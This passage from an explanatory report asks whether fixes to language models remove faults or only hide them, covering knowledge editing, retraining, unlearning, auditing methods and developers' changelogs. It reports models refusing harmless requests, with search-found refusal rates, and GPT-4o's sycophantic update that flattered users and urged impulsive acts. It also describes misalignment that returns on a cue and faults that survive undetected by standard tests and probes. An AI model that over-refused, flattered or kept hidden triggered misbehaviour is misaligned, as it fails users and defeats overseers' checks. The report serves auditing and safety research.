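These scores are a little harsh because of how Liu and colleagues chose the statements. They left out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit, so that a method wouldn't get credit for them. But they kept statements that the model had called true before the edit and false after it, and counted those as failures. The model had also received 2,000 edits by then, so some of its errors may come from accumulated damage. Still, these problems seem too small to explain a gap of 56 points.

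### Putting the old answer back in front of the model

The tests described so far never mention the old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) include it in the prompt. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the question.

In symbols, let f′ be the edited model, x a question about the fact, o the old answer and o∗ the new one. Let a be the added text, and a ⊕ x the added text followed by the question. An edit is superficial if

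f′(x) = o∗ but f′(a ⊕ x) = o

The researchers used three kinds of added text. For an edit that changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the added text could be a short Wikipedia summary about Biden, his name repeated, or the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" None of these includes the claim that Biden is still president, although the question comes close to suggesting it.

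In the main experiment, on Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all had 100 per cent efficacy. The old answer returned in these shares of cases:

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Old answer repeated | Question about the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

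AlphaEdit's 72.5 per cent failure rate applies only to facts on which another method had already failed. Xie and colleagues first edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND, and kept only the cases where at least one of them had returned to the old answer. If that happened for 5 facts in every 100, the test set would contain only those five. The share of superficial corrections among all the facts AlphaEdit edits could therefore be much lower.

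This selection of cases doesn't undermine the main finding, that an edit can have perfect efficacy and still fail when the prompt includes a paragraph of ordinary text. It also makes AlphaEdit's result more striking, since AlphaEdit wasn't used to choose the cases but did worst with the Wikipedia summary.

#### Was the old fact still there?

The researchers looked inside the edited models to find out where the old answer came from. The added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, where the edit takes effect. Some attention heads, small parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, then brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. In the Llama model edited with ROME, switching off the most active of these heads lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57 to 36 per cent and raised that of the new one from 16 to 21 per cent.

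This supports Hase and colleagues' idea that an edit outweighs a fact without removing it. It isn't conclusive, because the old answer was also in the prompt, and the heads could have been copying it from there instead of recalling it from training. Testing an unedited model would help here as well. If a paragraph about Biden could make that model stop giving a fact it had learned in training, the problem would be that the prompt easily changes the model's answers, not that the edit was weak.

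A publicised mistake can realistically end up in the model's prompt. A web search may bring in articles that quote it, or a user may begin by saying that ChatGPT used to count two r's in "strawberry". A fix that works only when nobody mentions the mistake would fail for the people most curious about it.

### Damage from repeated edits

A single edit may do little harm, but developers have more than one mistake to correct. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another and then tested all of them. Average success in realistic question answering fell to about 10 per cent, and the success rates for ROME and MEMIT were at or near zero on all three models.

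Fine-tuning performed best, with an average of 40.5 per cent, but it greatly reduced accuracy on unrelated questions. On Llama 3 8B, that accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent, while fine-tuning retained 23 per cent of the corrections. Making all 1,000 MEMIT edits in one batch worked better than making them separately, though no batch size brought either method to 30 per cent on that model.

In one experiment, researchers used the model-editing method MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well at the start but got steadily worse as later edits disturbed it. A developer who tested each fix only right after making it would miss this decline.

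#### A possible cause

Ren and colleagues think repeated edits do so much damage because the numbers inside a model vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose the typical variation is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An edit that adds 0.1 in both directions is 1 per cent of the typical variation in the first and ten times the typical variation in the second.

They define this relative change for a direction k as

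R = √n × |c| / σ

where c is the change that the edit causes in that direction, n is the number of sample inputs, and σ is a measure of how much the model normally varies there. The smaller σ is, the larger R becomes. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest σ was about 57 million times the smallest. If successive edits push the same way, their effects add up.

A large R doesn't prove that the model will behave badly, because its behaviour may not depend on that direction. Ren and colleagues found that larger relative changes correlated with less reliable edits (−0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT), but both measures could get worse simply because the number of edits grows. They found no clear relationship for AlphaEdit, and they describe the theory as a hypothesis that others could disprove.

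AlphaEdit also did much less damage than ROME. After 100 edits, the small reasoning model kept nearly all of its ability in mathematics with AlphaEdit, but its accuracy dropped almost to zero with ROME. However, a model edited with AlphaEdit could often recall a new fact without being able to use it. After a full dataset of corrections, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5 per cent on the edited questions but 8.6 per cent on questions that depended on the edited facts.

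### Retrieval did better than editing

Cohen and colleagues got their best results by leaving the weights alone, and so did Ren and colleagues, with newer models and methods. They included a system called SCR, which stores corrections as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question, and gives them to the model with the prompt. After a long series of edits to the small reasoning model, the scores were, in per cent:

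| | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Locality here means accuracy on unrelated questions. The unedited model answered only 15.5 per cent of them correctly. SCR did not measurably lower that score, while AlphaEdit roughly halved it. SCR also beat every weight-editing method in the factual tests on ordinary models, including one with 13 billion weights and one with 14 billion.

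The comparison favours SCR in one way, because SCR gives the model the right answer to read, but this is also why SCR works. A model that reads a new fact in plain language can use all its normal abilities to apply it, whereas a weight edit has to produce the same effect by changing numbers in a few layers. But SCR makes each reply slower, because the system has to search its store and process a longer prompt.

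SCR is a surface patch, because the fault returns as soon as someone removes the store of corrections. In these tests, though, it covered more of the questions users might ask than changing the weights did.

Retrieval does share one limit with editing: a stored note about "strawberry" wouldn't teach the model to count the r's in "cranberry".

### How much of this applies to commercial fixes?

The failure rates probably don't apply to developers' fixes of commercial models. Nearly all the edited models had between 6 and 14 billion weights, and commercial models are almost certainly much larger. Most of the edits also used a single statement, while a developer could train on thousands of varied examples, including questions, negations and follow-up facts.

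Supporters of editing can reasonably argue that the methods can improve, though each improvement so far has solved only part of the problem. RoSE raised success on instruction-style prompts by about 11 or 12 points over the best earlier method. Yang and colleagues present their study as proof that the usual scoring can mislead, not as a survey of every method, and Ren and colleagues say their results don't justify abandoning weight edits.

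The ways a test can mislead carry over better to other kinds of fix. A developer who trains on a few wordings and then tests on the same ones can get a perfect score from a narrow fix, whatever the method. Ordinary training may also suppress an old answer without removing it. Outsiders can run these harsher tests through a normal chat window, since none requires access to the weights.

What outsiders lack is the unedited model. An older snapshot is the best substitute, but a similar fact that never went viral can also help. "Pepper" has three p's, just as "strawberry" has three r's, and if the model counts both correctly when asked plainly, a tester can put the two words through the same questions:

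| Test | Publicised word | Comparison word |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | True or false: "strawberry" has exactly two r's. | True or false: "pepper" has exactly two p's. |
| Negation | Which is not the number of r's in "strawberry", two or three? | Which is not the number of p's in "pepper", two or three? |
| Old answer mentioned first | My friend counted two r's in "strawberry". How many are there? | My friend counted two p's in "pepper". How many are there? |
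| Further step | Does "strawberry" have more r's than "carrot"? | Does "pepper" have more p's than "apple"? |
| Longer answer | Write a paragraph about spelling "strawberry", including the number of r's. | Write a paragraph about spelling "pepper", including the number of p's. |

If the model does equally badly on both words, it probably has a general weakness with that kind of question. If it does well on "pepper" but goes back to saying "strawberry" has two r's, the developer has probably corrected the answer to the viral question without removing the old one. A single pair of words could mislead by chance, so several comparison words are better.

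## Does further training remove a behaviour or hide it?

Developers correct a model's behaviour more often by further post-training than by editing a few chosen weights. Training on many varied examples can avoid some of the problems with one-sentence edits. But several rules can fit the same examples, so the model may not learn the one the developer intended.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 versions of the car wash question, with different distances, all answered "drive". The model could learn to check whether the car has to be there, or it could learn to answer "drive" whenever a question gives a short distance and ends in "walk or drive". Both rules give the right answer to all 500 examples. To find out which one the model learned, the developer would need a question to which the rules give different answers, such as the one about buying a gift card.

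### Rules that nobody meant to teach

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting a user's mistakes. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these datasets chunks. The prompts within a chunk often share some wording or layout, and a model can learn to produce the behaviour in response to that wording or layout.

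When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something in the phrasing triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

Anthropic's training data is secret, so the researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has published its data. About 11,000 of its 940,000 examples teach the model to push back against users. In roughly 250 of those, the user makes a false assumption about an invention, for example by asking when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

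To check that these examples were the cause, the researchers retrained the model with different numbers of false and true invention questions. Removing false ones or adding true ones reduced the mistaken denials, and the model still rejected over 90 per cent of false claims. A developer fixing the car wash failure could likewise include questions where walking is the right answer.

Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Several of its training examples called for withholding technical details of that phone. They were meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions that named the product. Training a model on one viral prompt could go wrong in much the same way.

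#### Searching commercial models

For commercial models, the researchers built a search program called SURF. It starts with a description of a fault and a long list of features a prompt might have, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five features. The model under test answers them, and another model scores how clearly each answer shows the fault. Features from the high-scoring prompts appear more often in the next round.

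The researchers kept 75 results for each model and fault. These are the percentages that were real failures:

| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Analysis that ignores distress or other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
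| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Unneeded maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

The search selected prompts that triggered faults, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. The 100 per cent for GPT-5.1's refusals means that the program found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. A zero may mean only that the search didn't work for that fault. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models with newer ones.

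A prompt found by such a search could be a fluke that depends on its exact wording. To check this, the researchers took the 45 highest-scoring prompts in each of nine experiments, reworded each prompt 20 times and collected 100 answers to every rewording. The average failure rate was usually in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than with the original wording. Someone who retests a fault of this kind with 20 rewordings therefore has a good chance of finding it.

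One or two rewordings may not be enough. The researchers asked Haiku 4.5 about 2+5=7 in around 60 ways, 20 times each. Some of the results were:

| Wording | Share of answers that said "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |

Haiku always answered "no" to more than half of the wordings and never answered "no" to about a quarter. The researchers saw no clear pattern in which wordings fell into each group. A tester who tried only "Is it true that 2+5=7?" would have reported that the fault was gone.

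#### Later training and longer prompts

Ai2 released copies of Tülu 3 from three stages of post-training: after the worked examples, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after reinforcement learning. The unintended rules became stronger at some stages and weaker at others, but they generally didn't disappear. They also appeared in the largest version, which has 405 billion weights.

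Longer prompts did more to suppress the failures. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models made failures much rarer but didn't stop them. With Tülu 3, even unrelated example conversations placed before the question reduced the false denials about inventions. The same model could look fixed in an app with a long system prompt and faulty through the API, even if nobody had written a correction for that fault. This is another reason not to treat a difference between the app and the API as proof of a deliberate patch.

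### Faults that return on a cue

Developers may also try to train a known fault away. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, it gave almost no harmful answers to the eight standard test questions. They then added a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code examples. Harmful answers became about ten times more common, at 0.41 per cent. That is roughly ten of the 2,400 answers (100 to each question from each of three trained models), compared with one without the prompt. The retraining had removed most of the fault even when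 the cue was present, but the remainder would not have been found using the standard questions alone.

Mixing the two kinds of data in a single round of training produced a much larger effect. When 20 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the plain questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time with the Python prompt.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

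Outsiders can't see a commercial model's training data, so they have to guess the cues. The setting of the original failure is a sensible place to start. For the goblins, that means asking the model for the playful style of the old Nerdy personality.

### What remained inside

If a fault can return on a cue, something in the weights must still produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced such a fault to the weights of GPT-2 medium, a small model that sometimes continued sentences with obscenities or insults. The model's feed-forward layers contain pairs of keys and values. When the model's current state matches a key, the layer adds the paired value to that state. Some of these values made toxic words more likely.

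The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic values, like every other part of the model, had hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the model's state, so that the state matched the toxic keys less closely.

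To confirm this, they multiplied seven of those keys by ten. If training had reduced a match from 2 to 0.2, this would bring it back to 2. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its original level, while a standard measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text barely changed.

The training method may partly explain the result, because it penalises straying far from the original model. The researchers suggest that this encourages many small changes instead of one large one. GPT-2 medium is also much smaller than current models, so the experiment shows only that training can work this way.

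#### Bringing back forgotten facts

Unlearning is training that is meant to make a model forget something, usually because the knowledge is dangerous or private. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether it works:

1. Collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them into five groups.
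2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

The retraining gives no information about the fifth group. If the model can answer those questions again, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. The researchers measured this as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

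With Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for facts from the model's initial training.

The results were better for made-up birthdays that the researchers had taught the model in a later round of training. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, on questions with four options, so those two methods may really have removed most of the birthdays. If so, faults that come from post-training, as the goblins did, might be easier to remove than older ones. However, the birthdays are only one dataset, and they are facts, whereas the goblins were a habit.

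A model can recover a forgotten fact without related training. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rephrasing the question, or including five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored accuracy almost completely. Developers keep training their models for other purposes, so they could undo an ordinary fix without noticing.

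*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a recent survey, reports that Łucki and colleagues attacked several leading unlearning methods and found them about as easy to undo as safety training. They concluded that unlearning and safety training both mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it. A possible cause, according to the survey, is that one common method leaves the weights at a point where a small change in any of several directions is enough to undo the unlearning. Newer methods try to prevent this by training the model against the most damaging small change they can find.

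### Cases where removal held

The clearest successes come from models that were never trained on the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing material in 10,000 training steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of it than an unfiltered one, and the protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of the best existing post-training methods. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't weaken the protection, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training method.

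The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, possibly because a tendency doesn't depend on a small set of documents. A habit of mentioning goblins is a tendency, so OpenAI's decision to filter creature words from its training data may have been less effective than filtering out a fact would be.

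O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten biology documents full of errors to the training data, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This had no convincing benefit over filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions.

#### Identical answers, different insides

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why you can't tell from a model's answers alone whether an ability is gone, even if the answers are perfect. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

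The two models' answers did not differ meaningfully before the researchers trained both on Korean. During that training, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the researchers were trying to remove the ability to multiply and divide.

The researchers also trained a new network, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model. The new network relearned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied, so the hidden ability had not carried over. This method also mostly worked when the copied model had been through only imperfect unlearning.

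Developers already use distillation, which is training one model to copy another, to make models that are cheaper to run. A cheap model distilled from a corrected one might therefore be more thoroughly fixed than the model it copies. This is speculative, because the language models in the experiment had only 100 million weights. Full distillation also takes a lot of computation. A compromise that partly scrambles the old weights before the copying step matched the durability of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

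Developers can also plan for removal before they train a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine chosen knowledge to particular weights during training, so that a developer can delete those weights later. The removal held up against retraining, but the method makes the original training less efficient and can't be used on a model that has already been trained.

### What an auditor with access can check

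An auditor who can train the model, or read its internal activity, can look for a suppressed fault directly.

#### Relearning tests

How quickly an old behaviour returns during retraining means little by itself, because almost any model could learn to mention goblins from enough examples. The auditor needs to compare the model with one that never had the fault, as in the Korean experiment, or use a design like Deeb and Roger's, in which the retraining leaves out what the final test measures.

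To test whether the goblin habit was removed or hidden, an auditor could train the corrected model on answers full of goblins and gremlins, then count how often it mentions raccoons and pigeons, which were part of the same habit. The auditor would repeat this with a model from before the habit began. If only the corrected model began mentioning raccoons and pigeons more often, the old habit was probably still there.

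This wouldn't work for letter counting, because practice on one word can help with others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same problem with skills such as coding. The auditor could instead train the model on unrelated text and see whether the old miscounts come back.

Comparisons between two fixes also need equal starting points. If one model correctly answers 30 per cent of questions on the material it was meant to forget before retraining and another answers 45 per cent, the size of the later rise doesn't show which still holds more knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves copies of the models throughout unlearning and compares those with nearly the same accuracy. Less knowledge still returned with the paper's own method than with the methods it was compared against.

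Outsiders could run a relearning test without a model's weights if its developer lets customers train it through an API. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in this way, through OpenAI's API.

#### Comparing activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to find out what a model was recently trained on by using its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. The researchers run the old and new versions of the model on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtract one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens, and average the results. They then translate the average difference into the words it most resembles. They also add it to the new version's activations to see what the model writes.

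For one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference produced words such as "culinary", even though the web texts had nothing to do with baking. The researchers gave results like these to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject and over 30 times better on specific details.

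If an auditor ran this test on a letter-counting fix and the words "strawberry" and "fruit" came up, the likely explanation would be narrow training on the viral prompt. The absence of such words would prove little, because mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, and developers often do this anyway.

#### Searching for features

A more detailed comparison uses a crosscoder, a program that breaks down the activations of two model versions into a shared list of features. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as false information or a personal question. The crosscoder gives every feature two directions, one for each version. If the direction for the old version has length a and the direction for the new version has length b, the score

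½ × (1 + (b − a) / max(a, b))

is 1 for a feature that seems to exist only in the new version, 0 for one that seems to exist only in the old version, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both.

These scores can be badly wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chatbot training. With the original kind of crosscoder, most of the features that seemed new were already in the older version. One cause is that the crosscoder's training penalises long directions, so it can shrink a weak one to zero even though the feature is still there. The other is that the crosscoder can represent the same concept with different features in the two versions.

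To catch these errors, the researchers take a supposedly new feature and calculate the amount of it that best matches each version's activations. If the amounts are 0.6 for the old version and 0.8 for the new one, the ratio is 0.75 and the feature is not really new. A ratio near zero means the feature probably is new. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features instead of penalising length, which largely avoided the problem.

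The reverse error would be worse for someone checking a fix. The penalty applies to both versions, so it could presumably also shrink a feature to zero in the corrected model, which would make a suppressed fault look deleted.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model from the start. In an artificial test where the researchers knew the right answers, this method found more of the real differences but also raised more false alarms. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking an extra one. An auditor can check a suspect feature by strengthening it and seeing whether the old behaviour returns, much as the GPT-2 researchers did with the toxic keys.

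Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence than finding one. Auditors often use a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. According to Deeb and Roger, probes do poorly on models trained with one popular unlearning method, yet cleverly written prompts can still extract the knowledge that the method was meant to remove.

### Does a suppressed fault count as fixed?

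If no prompt that anyone tries brings back the fault, but an auditor can revive it by changing a few of the model's key vectors, then the fault is fixed for users, who can't change those vectors from a chat window. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. Complete removal could even do harm, because a model should still be able to write a fairy tale about goblins.

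The argument against calling it fixed is that "unreachable" usually means only that nobody has reached it yet. Testers can't try every prompt, and the fishing-trip experiment shows how ordinary a cue can be. The weights may also change, because the developer will probably train the model further and business customers may adapt it to their own work. Doshi and Stickland found that harmless training of this kind could undo a suppression, as did O'Brien and colleagues. If the weights are public, anyone can also undo it on purpose.

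Whether it matters that a behaviour was hidden rather than removed depends mainly on how long the fix has to last. For a miscounted letter in a version of a closed model that won't change, suppression is good enough if it survives varied tests, including ones that recreate the original setting. It shouldn't count as a lasting fix for a model that people will keep training, and the developer should test for the old fault after every new round of training. Suppression is not enough for a dangerous ability in a model with public weights.

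## What do developers disclose about fixes, and what should a changelog say?

An outsider needs old snapshots, fresh questions and some statistics to guess where a developer made a fix and how far it reaches. The developer knows where it made the change and often has test results, but how much of this it publishes varies widely, even within one company. After dealing with a version of ChatGPT that flattered users in 2025, OpenAI promised better notices.

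### The flattering update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. In its release note of 25 April, OpenAI mentioned better decisions about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

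OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable for the GPT-4o update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was a surface patch, needed only for the day or two until the rollback took the faulty weights out of use.

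A rollback undoes only what the update added. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April, so the restored version may have had a milder form of the same fault.

#### Two explanations

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its 2 May post is more detailed and more cautious. OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

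This can happen without anyone intending to reward flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90 per cent of the total and user approval the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

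OpenAI also openly explained why it launched the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company relied on the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

The two posts explain the cause well but give little evidence about the fix. They include no measurements of sycophancy from before the update, while it was live or after the rollback, and they don't quote the temporary instruction. The release note doesn't name a snapshot of the faulty version. An outsider could compare the two versions only with replies collected during the few days when the faulty one was live.

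### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In the May post, OpenAI admitted it hadn't properly announced the update because it had expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to tell users about future changes to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, along with any known limitations.

The table shows some later entries in the company's release notes. The last comes from *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such notices.

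| Date of entry | Change announced | Where OpenAI made it | Known limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | GPT-4o uses the image tool more reliably | System instructions | None given |
| 7 June 2025 | More natural speech in voice mode | Not stated | Uneven sound quality, and stray noises resembling adverts or music |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant responds better to people in distress | Training and routing | None given |
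| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant is more conversational | System prompt | None given |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teaser phrases | Not stated | None given |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant is easier to read | Not stated | Loss of the canvas writing feature |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 is more concise and flatters less | Not stated | None given |

The voice entry of June 2025 is close to what OpenAI had promised. By 2026, OpenAI's short notes on Instant models no longer listed remaining faults. The October note is about flattery, the same kind of fault that prompted the promise. It specifies that the change applied to free and Go accounts and to people who hadn't signed in, while the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro stayed the same. But it gives no measure of how much less the model flatters people, so a tester would know which account to use but not what result to expect.

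Some notices came late. OpenAI didn't record its January 2026 cut in thinking time until 4 February, 25 days after making it.

Changes outside the model have caused more trouble. In September 2025, ChatGPT began switching some emotional conversations to a different model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and reports that users couldn't turn the switching off. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a system it had mentioned before, that the system switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI had promised to announce changes to its models, which strictly speaking doesn't cover a router, but a router also changes the answers users see.

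The strawberry fix raises the same difficulty. OpenAI may have changed the model without a release note, which would break the promise. It may have changed another layer, which the promise doesn't clearly cover. Or it may have changed nothing that week and noticed that ChatGPT now passed.

#### Why the notes are so vague

In August 2024, OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then explained that it would have liked to describe the differences but was still researching how to measure them. That is a fair reason for a vague note about a general update, which combines many small adjustments to training, but a poor excuse when the company has publicly claimed to have fixed a particular mistake, because it has already chosen the behaviour to measure.

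OpenAI publishes measurements for some updates. When it announced an improved GPT-5.6 Sol, it reported that responses to financial, medical and legal prompts in an internal test were 68 per cent less likely to contain at least one factual error than those from GPT-5.5 Instant. This is much more informative than "more accurate", but it leaves out the original error rate. A 68 per cent fall could be from 50 faulty responses in 100 to 16, or from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300.

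### What other developers publish

Retests depend heavily on model versions that stay fixed. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an essay from the non-profit research group TAIRC, compares three developers' policies. Anthropic's dated model names always refer to the same version. Google's stable names usually do too, but Google can switch its "latest" names to a newer model, with advance notice if the change could break customers' software. OpenAI publishes notice periods before it retires models. Testers can't query a model after it is retired, so they need to collect its replies before that date.

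These policies mainly help people who use the API, though apps occasionally offer something similar. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default on 5 May 2026, OpenAI let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months. During that time, a subscriber could have asked both models to count the r's in "cranberry" to see whether the new one was better. But the comparison wouldn't have shown what OpenAI had changed a week before the switch, because the old model may already have included the fix.

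#### Published prompts

Anthropic has the most useful public record of system prompts among the cases here. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the company publishes past versions as well as current ones. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt from October 2025 and a revision from January 2026.

A prompt history can show when a patch was added and when it was removed. Earlier Claude models had learned that Donald Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, so they could deny that he was president after the 2024 election. Anthropic addressed this with an instruction in the system prompt. In a separate post, Willison found that the instruction was gone from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. An outsider can infer that the instruction had covered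 a gap in the older models' knowledge, and can test whether the new model answers correctly without it.

The record has large gaps, though. Anthropic says it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses only in some chats with web search turned off. It keeps the versions for other chats private. Willison adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its products for coding and office work, and that the published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. A letter-counting fix in a tool description would therefore not appear in the published prompt.

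xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made the chatbot raise a conspiracy theory in unrelated conversations. Publication alone doesn't prevent such changes. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, points out that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no measures against unauthorised prompt changes, although Chan attributes Grok's antisemitic comments that July to one.

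#### What the transparency reviews found

Outside reviewers have paid little attention to records of fixes. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and rated the organisations on four practices: sharing usage data, research on social effects, reports of incidents and policy violations, and feedback from users. It did not rate them on keeping a record of changes.

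Incident reporting is the closest of the four and was also the weakest. The leading organisations had made moderate progress on it since 2025, and the rest had made only limited progress. Partnership on AI found that developers voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society. It also warned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead developers to share information privately.

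Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100, provides similar evidence. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to TAIRC's essay. But the index covers much more than updates, including training data and computing resources. The 2025 edition also added new criteria and companies, so the fall doesn't prove that companies scored in both years became more secretive.

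### What the law requires

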